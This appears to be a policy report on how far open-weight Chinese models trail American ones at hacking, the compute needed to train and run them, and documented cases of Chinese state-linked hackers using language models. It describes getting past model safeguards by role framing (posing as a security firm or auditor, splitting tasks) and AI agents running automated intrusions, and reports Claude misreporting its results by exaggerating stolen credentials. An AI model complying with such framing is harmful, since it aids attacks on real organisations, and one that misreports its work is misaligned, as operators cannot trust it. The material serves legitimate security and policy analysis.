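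The researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the general ability of open-weight models published since May 2024 with that of closed models, using one fixed version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of his work, reports that open-weight models usually lag by two to six months. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

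Two other groups estimate that open models lag by about four months. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) uses Epoch's own index, which combines many tests. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, got 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla favours open models, and its technology chief has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy, but its figure agrees with Epoch AI's.

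| Who measured | Model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber ranges | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
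| DeepSeek, as reported by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on each day, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, as reported by HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General ability | 64 days |

How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on CAISI's. A developer can pick tests on which its model does well, and a model's training data may include questions from public tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, so its figure is more trustworthy.

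Even on a single range, the estimated gap between Kimi K3 and American models depends on the measure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Mythos Preview first did, but its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was five months old. On full attacks in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored zero, so no leading American model had a comparable result.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's 64 days is the lag on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, when the gap was smallest. The matching American model was Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI measures the gap every day and takes the average, which is one reason its figure is higher. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, which excludes models such as Mythos Preview that developers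 first gave to selected partners.

A lag in months doesn't show how much less a model can do. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that an open-weight model can match a closed one from a few months earlier while the newest closed model is already far ahead of both. CAISI measures that distance by giving each model a score for general ability, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by:

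10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

The practical gap for attackers may be smaller than these figures suggest, because AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards before testing them. Hackers who download a Chinese model can use its full capabilities, while those who use the public versions of the American models have to get past the safeguards. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks.

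The best estimate is therefore that open-weight models were four to seven months behind American ones at hacking in the middle of 2026, down from six to ten the year before. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the lag further, but that can't be worked out from a score on Moonshot's internal test alone. AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag stays the same, an open-weight model that could solve Zero Energy would appear between about January and April 2027. AISI has said that comparable abilities may reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg. But it measured the lag using models that matched American ones from before April 2026, and it warned that open-weight developers might take longer to match the larger jumps since then.

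## How much computing power cyber capability takes

Whether a chip shortage could delay a Chinese model that can take over a hardened network depends on how the chips are used. Developers use them to run experiments, train the model and then let it practise tasks such as breaking into test machines, while attackers use them to run the finished model. These uses require vastly different amounts of computing power, so a shortage that delays one may hardly affect another.

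### Training the model

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the figures needed to apply the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a collection of small networks of which only a few process each token. Only these active parameters count in the calculation. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, so:

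6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

Nvidia's H100 and H200 can both perform about 989 trillion operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning 40 per cent of top speed, 2,048 H100s would train Kimi K2 in about six weeks, using 2.1 million chip-hours.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the same kinds of figures for their 2026 models, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) respectively. The table applies the same assumptions to both models.

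| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 2,048 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 million | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 million | 5 weeks |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 million | 14 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 million | 20 weeks |

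A utilisation of 40 per cent may be too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, assumed 15 to 35 per cent for Chinese companies using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At those rates, training Kimi K2 would take 7 to 16 weeks. The rule also leaves out most of the work of relating each token to earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. On the other hand, training with 8-bit numbers can roughly double the chips' speed.

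None of this changes the order of magnitude. The final run for V4 Pro would cost about $10 million to $20 million, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

Newer models take more computing power to train. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters for K3. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as its rivals used, the run took 1.9 × 10^25 operations. That would occupy 2,048 chips for nine months, or 10,000 chips for eight weeks. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 control on model weights, would occupy 2,048 chips for almost four years. So a few thousand chips are enough to train a model like V4 Pro, but training much larger models in a reasonable time takes tens of thousands.

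### The experiments before the final run

Most of a developer's research compute never goes into a released model. Companies also test methods at small scale, generate training data and train models that they abandon. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from a model that generates video. Without that model's final run, the share would be about 12 per cent, or somewhat more if the model also required a lot of research.

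Because companies rent chips by the hour, these shares of spending are also roughly shares of chip-hours. If DeepSeek's share is between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, the 6.8 million chip-hours for V4 Pro's final run imply a total of 30 million to 71 million. On 2,048 chips, that would take between 20 months and four years. The estimate is crude because the shares are averages over all of a company's models, but it shows why counting only the final run underestimates how many chips a developer needs.

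A company that follows others can skip some of this work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite little public information. Several developers also matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, some with several times less compute. If followers always saved this much, they should spend a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax might fit that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

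Copying also takes time. Even a developer that immediately understood a rival's new method would need a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months. Part of the current lag of four to seven months may therefore have little to do with chips, and that part would remain as long as Chinese developers were following American ones.

### Practice on security tasks

After training a model to predict text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning. To improve its hacking, they could have it try a task many times, each time in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer that it can't damage or escape from. A program would check whether each attempt succeeded, for instance whether the model managed to read a secret file. The developers would then adjust the model's weights to make the steps in the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek used a method of this kind to train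 separate versions of V4 for mathematics, programming and other fields, scoring each attempt against others at the same task. It then combined the versions.

Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes another 6, so the total is about 8. Suppose a model the size of Kimi K2 makes a million attempts at short security tasks, writing or reading 100,000 new tokens in each:

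8 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations

Utilisation is lower here than in training, because the model generates text one token at a time. At 10 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would finish in three days. If the tasks were long intrusions with a million new tokens each, the same number of attempts would take a month and use about a third of the chip-hours of Kimi K2's original training. These task numbers are invented, but they show that the computing power needed depends mostly on how long the attempts are. Any large company can have a model practise cheaply on short puzzles, but practice on whole intrusions could become one of its main expenses.

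Reinforcement learning also works poorly if the model never succeeds, because it learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail equally. Kimi K3 never completed a full attack in ExploitBench, so Moonshot would have had to reward partial progress or start with easier tasks. More practice can therefore only partly make up for a weaker starting model.

General practice probably matters more to a model's hacking ability than practice on security tasks. Moonshot removed cyberattacks from the practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model kept most of its gain in hacking ability. The amount of general practice can be very large. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes 51.2 million sandboxes for training and testing K3. The sandboxes are virtual machines that can run on ordinary server processors, but the model's attempts in them require AI chips.

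### Running the model during an attack

AISI allows 100 million tokens for each attempt on its cyber ranges. At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, one attempt by a model the size of Kimi K2 takes:

2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations

At 10 per cent utilisation, an H100 does about 10^14 operations a second, so one attempt would take a single chip 18 hours. A thousand chips could make about 1,300 attempts a day. The compute used to train Kimi K2 would be enough for more than 100,000 attempts, even allowing for lower utilisation than in training.

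The result depends heavily on the assumptions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the range with a weakly defended network, until it had at least 30 million tokens. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hardened Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's size, so the table uses Kimi K3's size instead.

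| Model size | Tokens per attempt | Utilisation | Chip-hours per attempt | Attempts a day on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 100 million | 10% | 18 | 1,300 |
| Kimi K2 | 30 million | 10% | 5.4 | 4,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 10% | 58 | 410 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 million | 10% | 43 | 560 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 5% | 117 | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million, 90% of them from a cache | 10% | 5.8 | 4,100 |
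| Kimi K3 | 1 billion | 10% | 580 | 41 |

Caching makes the most important difference. At every step, an agent sends the model its whole work history, and a test counts those tokens each time, but a well-run server stores its earlier calculations instead of repeating them. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that the company's servers find more than 90 per cent of the input in a cache when customers use the model for programming, which resembles hacking in this respect.

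Prices suggest that even the row with a cache may overstate the computing power needed. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. By the simple rule, the V4 Pro run would need 27 chip-hours at 10 per cent utilisation, which would cost $41 to $83 to rent. DeepSeek may sell below cost, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 35- to 70-fold difference. Caching and better utilisation probably explain most of it. If the price is anywhere near the true cost, a thousand chips could run tens of thousands of attempts a day.

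However, no attacker can run such a model on one chip. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The parameters alone would need 18 chips, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64. At the table's more cautious rate, 64 H100s could make about 26 attempts a day, and renting them for a day would cost roughly $2,300 to $4,600. The chips don't have to be American, since Z.ai has adapted GLM-5 to run on seven makes of Chinese chip, including Huawei's.

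Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, 26 attempts a day might produce two or three successes on the same test, and possibly none against a company that was watching for attacks.

### When more tokens help

An attacker with more chips can attack more targets, or let the model work longer on each. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* measured the benefit of working longer. AISI and Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, and found that newer models made good use of it. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

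Each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gave the illustration of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. An attacker with half as many chips could attack the same number of targets with a success rate about 5 points lower, or attack half as many at the same success rate. A shortage of chips therefore reduces the scale of a campaign much more than it reduces the chance of breaking into one chosen network.

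Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI found that when a task takes a human expert twice as long, the shortest successful run by any model uses about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, and with 50 million they could reliably do tasks that take about 14 hours.

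The point at which more tokens stop helping depends on the model and the task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that on easier tasks the gains slowed after about 150,000 tokens, and that nearly all successes came within 2.5 million. One model reached that limit in 81 per cent of its failures on the hacking test Cybench, but the results gave little reason to think it would have succeeded with more tokens.

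*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) rarely found a point at which extra tokens stopped helping stronger models. It counted a model's performance as flat if, at the end of the test, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On 71 separate hacking tasks, none of ten models had flattened at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of five had flattened by 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weaker of the two, seemed to have met steps it could not do, while a later version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. AISI had found the earlier version of Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens.

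More attempts did not help GPT-5.6 Sol either, since it failed on Zero Energy every time. Extra inference helps most when a model can already do each step some of the time. When it can't, an attacker wastes the tokens, and AISI found that the cost per success eventually rises as failing runs go on longer. An attacker therefore can't fully make up for a weak model by running it on more chips, so limits on training also restrict what attackers can do.

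The programmer Simon Willison (2026) sees a race in these results, and quotes Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". If that is right, a country with fewer chips is at a disadvantage in both attack and defence. But defenders need to repair each flaw only once, and attackers must then find one that the defenders missed. Extra tokens may also help one side more than the other. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger token budgets improved results on Cybench, at very different rates for different models, but made no meaningful difference on a test of defensive work. That test covers investigating attacks rather than finding flaws in advance, so the result is only weak evidence against Breunig's argument.

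### How fast the requirement falls

The training figures above show how much compute each developer used at the time. Better methods and data can let later developers reach the same ability with less. To measure this decline, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took models of about the same estimated ability, selected each one that used less training compute than all earlier ones, and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute required.

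Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods were about 2.5 times as efficient as those of K2, released a year earlier, which is just below that range. These figures are for general ability, and nobody has published a comparable one for hacking. The compute needed for hacking could fall faster because developers can check the results automatically.

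Amodei's guess of a fourfold fall each year lies within Barnett's range. At any constant rate, the delay that a shortage causes is:

delay in years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly fall)

The shortfall is the compute needed at the start divided by the compute the developer has. The table assumes the developer gets no more chips, so it gives the longest delay for each case.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Half the compute needed | A tenth | A hundredth |
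|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10 times | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, China could eventually reach that ability with a fixed number of chips, even if it started with a hundredth of the compute required. To deny China the ability permanently, the United States would have to cut China's compute as fast as the requirement falls. Even at the slowest rate in the table, that means a cut of at least 60 per cent every year. Chip controls can plausibly delay an ability by months or a few years, but they can hardly prevent China from ever gaining it.

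The observed lag is shorter than the table would suggest for a country with a tenth of American compute. To close a tenfold gap in seven months, Chinese developers would need the compute requirement to fall by a factor of about 50 a year, near the top of Barnett's range. More likely, the effective gap is smaller. If the requirement falls fourfold a year, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a gap of only about twofold. Epoch AI thinks that training on American models' outputs can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. That would explain much of the difference, and so would a smaller gap in chips between the leading companies than between the two countries.

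Efficiency may also improve faster for developers with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated that two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the improvement in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs, so small developers gained less than the average suggests, and future methods might favour the United States in the same way. But both changes are public, and Chinese companies already train at a scale where they work well.

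The leading models also keep improving. As Amodei argued, American developers make the same savings, so a constant gap in compute produces a roughly constant lag in months. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models can do was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the trailing models can handle. Controls might keep China from having the best model at any given time, even though they can't keep it from getting each model's abilities later.

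### What a shortage of chips could limit

Experiments are the most likely of the four uses to be constrained by chip controls. Experiments take the most chip-hours, and a government can't easily protect them by giving its hackers priority. Hacking ability comes largely from general progress, so the government would have to give priority to a leading developer's whole research programme. Final training runs are vulnerable only at the largest scale, where a developer needs tens of thousands of good chips connected for months. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. Controls could slow the general practice that a leading model needs, or practice on very long intrusions, but a company with a thousand chips can teach an existing model short security tasks in days.

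Inference for attacks is the hardest use of compute to limit. A shortage does affect commercial use, and genaiassembling reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's release because it lacked compute. But a hacking group needs much less. Chip controls might reduce a campaign of millions of long attempts if the group had to compete with paying customers for chips. To stop the group from using K3 against a single network, controls would have to keep it from getting or renting 64 chips for a day.

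## Evidence that Chinese state-linked hackers use language models

Since February 2024, AI developers, security companies and US officials have reported about a dozen cases of Chinese hackers using language models. In each case, which model the hackers used and whose chips it ran on are both relevant to the chip controls. Investigators have often identified the model but hardly ever the chips.

The reports also differ in how firmly they connect the hackers to the Chinese state. Investigators compare the malware, servers and targets in an attack with those in earlier ones, and give each group they recognise a code name. Microsoft's names for China-based groups end in "Typhoon", and those of the American security company CrowdStrike end in "Panda". When a company calls a group "China-nexus" or "state-aligned", it usually means the group's targets and methods fit the interests of the Chinese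 state, though the company may not know who gives the orders. "Chinese-speaking" is a much weaker label, because it can also describe ordinary criminals.

### Chatbots as assistants

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first cases in February 2024. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that Microsoft's analysts started from servers they had already linked to known hacking groups and shared their findings with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its models. Two of the groups were affiliated with the Chinese state, according to ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI*.

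Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked hacking group, used OpenAI's models to look up companies and security tools, fix code and write text that may have been meant for deceptive emails. Salmon Typhoon, another such group, used them to translate technical papers and ask about intelligence agencies and other hackers. The model refused to help Salmon Typhoon with code that looked malicious. OpenAI closed both groups' accounts. At the time, Microsoft had found no significant attack that relied on the models.

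This attribution is among the firmest in the record because Microsoft had followed both groups for years. But with this method, Microsoft could detect only groups it already knew about and that used OpenAI's models.

### Claude Code against about 30 targets

In November 2025, Anthropic described a much more ambitious operation. It had detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. By its account, the attacks went like this:

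1. Human operators chose the targets and connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools.
2. They told Claude that it was working for a security company that was testing its clients' defences, and gave it small tasks that looked harmless one at a time.
3. Claude explored the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.
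4. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the use of a flaw or the removal of data.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a small number of the 30 or so attacks succeeded. Claude exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

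Outside researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the servers involved. Without these, other companies couldn't look for the same group or test the attribution. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, saw nothing new in the methods.

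Tentler's doubt looks weaker now, because government testers have since watched models take over whole simulated networks. The complaint about evidence still stands, and the headline figure can overstate the agent's role. If an agent runs a thousand routine scans while a person makes five decisions, the agent has done nearly all the work by number of actions, but the five decisions may have mattered most.

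Claude ran on computers that Anthropic owned or rented, so the chip controls did not affect the attack. Better checks on accounts might have stopped it earlier.

### Claude and DeepSeek on the same servers

By the summer of 2026, investigators were finding that hackers used Chinese models alongside American ones. In June, researchers at the security company Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code, attack scripts and the operators' own logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The operators had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan ways around defences, rework existing attacks and produce fake login pages. They took employee data from a Thai government system and got into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints. Their targets in Taiwan included a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms company.

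SC Media calls the hackers "Chinese actors" and describes their methods as typical of groups based in China, but it does not allege a link to the state. The security company Deepwatch, describing what appears to be the same campaign, attributes the attacks "with high confidence" to "suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators", though the word "suspected" leaves some doubt. The government targets fit espionage, but the same people also stole administrators' passwords through a payment platform, which fits ordinary crime at least as well. The state link is therefore best treated as likely but unproven.

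We can learn little about chips from the servers' location, because a server that stores scripts and sends requests to a language model over the internet needs no AI chips of its own. DeepSeek sells this kind of access to V4 Pro. Deepwatch describes the operators as using DeepSeek's model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Claude Code is a program that sends tasks to a model, and users can connect it to models from other companies, so Claude itself may have done only part of the work.

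The trade publication Infosecurity Magazine describes several other cases in an overview. The security company TrendAI reported in October 2026 that a Chinese group it calls Earth Krahang had used generative AI to turn a published demonstration of a software flaw into a tool that could scan large numbers of servers for that flaw. TrendAI also found a suspected Chinese hacker using Claude Code to explore a network that had already been breached, steal passwords, move to other machines and create decoy files. TrendAI had only low confidence that this hacker belonged to a known group, Earth Lamia.

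The second hacker accessed the model through relay services similar to the proxies that Chinese developers use for distillation, so Anthropic might have seen only another account under a false name.

In a separate operation against organisations in Taiwan, several AI agents divided the work and researched targets at the same time. When one route failed, another agent looked for a different one. The investigators couldn't tell which model ran the agents.

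Google has reported that Chinese groups use AI and have tried to steal it. In research published in May, it described hackers who told models to act as a senior security auditor, a common way around safeguards, and then asked about flaws in particular devices. Others gave a model a large collection of past software flaws to help it find similar ones. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a Chinese hacker who tried to build an automated attack tool with Gemini, Google's model.

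Google's September report, which was mainly about theft, found that Chinese groups sought proprietary AI research and models from government, military, healthcare and media organisations as well as AI laboratories. The danger that they will steal a strong model's weights seems real, because security reviews by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reportedly found that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes Anthropic's reply that RAND had no access to its systems.

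### TeamT5's doubling

The only published estimate of how much language models have helped Chinese state groups overall comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company. It found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg article in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that the researchers couldn't always identify the model, but generally found DeepSeek's models popular because they perform well and users can customise them.

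This before-and-after comparison does not show that AI caused the whole increase. The groups might have recruited more people or received new orders in the same period, and TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them. The count also includes failed attacks. It is still plausible that AI increased the number of attacks, because a group that hands its routine work to a model can attack more organisations with the same staff.

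CrowdStrike's figures also suggest that attackers are using AI agents more. It counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). These counts cover all kinds of attackers, not only those linked to the Chinese state. Part of the increase may come from better detection, because CrowdStrike published its first findings on a new hacking tool called Artex in early October and then knew what to look for.

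### Artex, a tool without a model

On 26 July 2026, a Chinese engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 put Artex on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Artex uses AI agents for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the engineer had already built a popular program for scanning networks.

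The operator gives Artex a goal. A main agent passes work to planning agents, which break the intrusion into tasks, and to worker agents, which carry out those tasks with existing hacking tools. All the agents record what they learn in a shared map of the target. When they get into one system, Artex immediately assigns more agents to the next stage.

Artex has no language model of its own. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Artex's documentation suggests that it can use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or any other service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Operators can therefore switch models whenever they like, including when a developer closes their account.

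The author withdrew the code on 8 October, after reports of attacks. He said that he had nothing to do with the attacks and had meant the tool for authorised tests. By then, other people already had copies. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of the program into 11 families of modified copies. One package, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a hidden way for outsiders to take over the computer running it, so some of the hackers' own computers may have been exposed. In November, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed to own Artex and began selling a version called Artex Pro. Microsoft doesn't connect ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

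The best evidence about which models attackers use comes from an FBI alert of 13 November. The FBI analysed copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that these copies mostly used Chinese models, with DeepSeek's Flash models dominating. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) quotes three reasons: a good balance of abilities, a fairly low price and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Flash is the smaller and cheaper of DeepSeek's two lines, so most of these attackers weren't choosing the strongest Chinese model available.

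The FBI's finding covers both criminals and spies, and many criminals use Artex. CrowdStrike attributed thefts from South Korean financial companies to a China-based person who was motivated by money and probably had no connection to the state. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), that hacker ran Artex on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and used Grok, an American model, and a model from Z.ai in Claude Code sessions. Someone working alone, without a government's resources, therefore had much the same tools as the state-linked groups.

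### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

Microsoft attributed one of the largest Artex campaigns to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group it has followed since 2021. The group broke into the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, an American company that supplies software to IT firms, and used the access to try to reach the company's customers.

Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, reports that Storm-0940 tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems at a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute. In some cases it gained privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours, but most of its attempts failed. The 2,250 figure counts attempted breaches, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out, though news reports have sometimes presented them all as successful. The security company Huntress identified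 at least 162 compromised customers' systems, about 7 per cent of the number targeted, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

A short script can try passwords just as quickly, so the rate of sign-ins has little to do with language models. The models helped by deciding what to try next, and the three-hour figure is a better measure of that. Microsoft attributed the campaign firmly, but the published accounts don't name the model.

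### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

The most detailed evidence is CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group it has followed since 2021. The group began using Artex on 17 October 2026 and, over the next 11 days, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single Artex installation. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor companies among the targets.

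CrowdStrike recovered transcripts that showed the group's instructions. A person stepped in at decision points and wrote to the agents in Chinese. The Vanguard USA reports that in one case the operator told them to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's security software. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hackers, said that a person typing commands usually manages up to 40 an hour, whereas Artex could exceed 1,500.

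Artex ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. In a briefing to South Korean reporters, Meyers described Vapor Panda as a sophisticated group that could now attack hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

It is less clear how many of the attacks worked. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations, less than 5 per cent of the targets. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 organisations, or 70 per cent, had been breached. The larger number includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the hackers got in. The hackers therefore breached at least nine organisations, and the true number could be many times higher.

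The hackers also relied on earlier thefts. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the body's mail server containing keys that still worked. The agent used the keys to read officials' email, found remote access settings in a sent message, and combined these with a key from another leak to reach the internal network. Without the stolen files, an attacker using the same model would probably have found this target much harder to breach.

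A report from the Russian security company Kaspersky, published shortly afterwards, describes a smaller campaign that used a different open-source tool, CyberStrikeAI, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in manually. Once they had installed software that let a language model send commands to the victim's machine, they took control of administrators' accounts within three to four days. Chinese comments in the scripts suggest that the attackers speak Chinese, but Kaspersky didn't connect them to any known group.

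### The breaches at the CIA and FBI

In late November, Microsoft added Salt Typhoon and another Chinese group, Crystal Typhoon, to its list of Artex users. Salt Typhoon is China's best-known hacking group because it broke into at least eight American telecoms companies and intercepted the calls of people in government. It had done this by December 2024, long before Artex existed. Help Net Security's examples of the group's work all predate the tool, so they aren't evidence of what AI has added.

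American government agencies were also victims of Artex. The New York Times reported in November that hackers had broken into a system used by the CIA and two other intelligence agencies. In early December, it reported that US officials now thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some officials and experts also thought such hackers had probably used Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department.

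On the known facts, the breaches look less serious than the agencies' names suggest. The system used by the CIA mainly held material gathered from public sources, and officials said the hackers hadn't reached classified information, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. As of early December, it was unclear how much the hackers had reached altogether. It was also unclear whether Beijing's hackers had done anything different from the opportunistic probing of earlier campaigns, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. Specialists did find the number of simultaneous intrusions unusual. President Trump played the matter down, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

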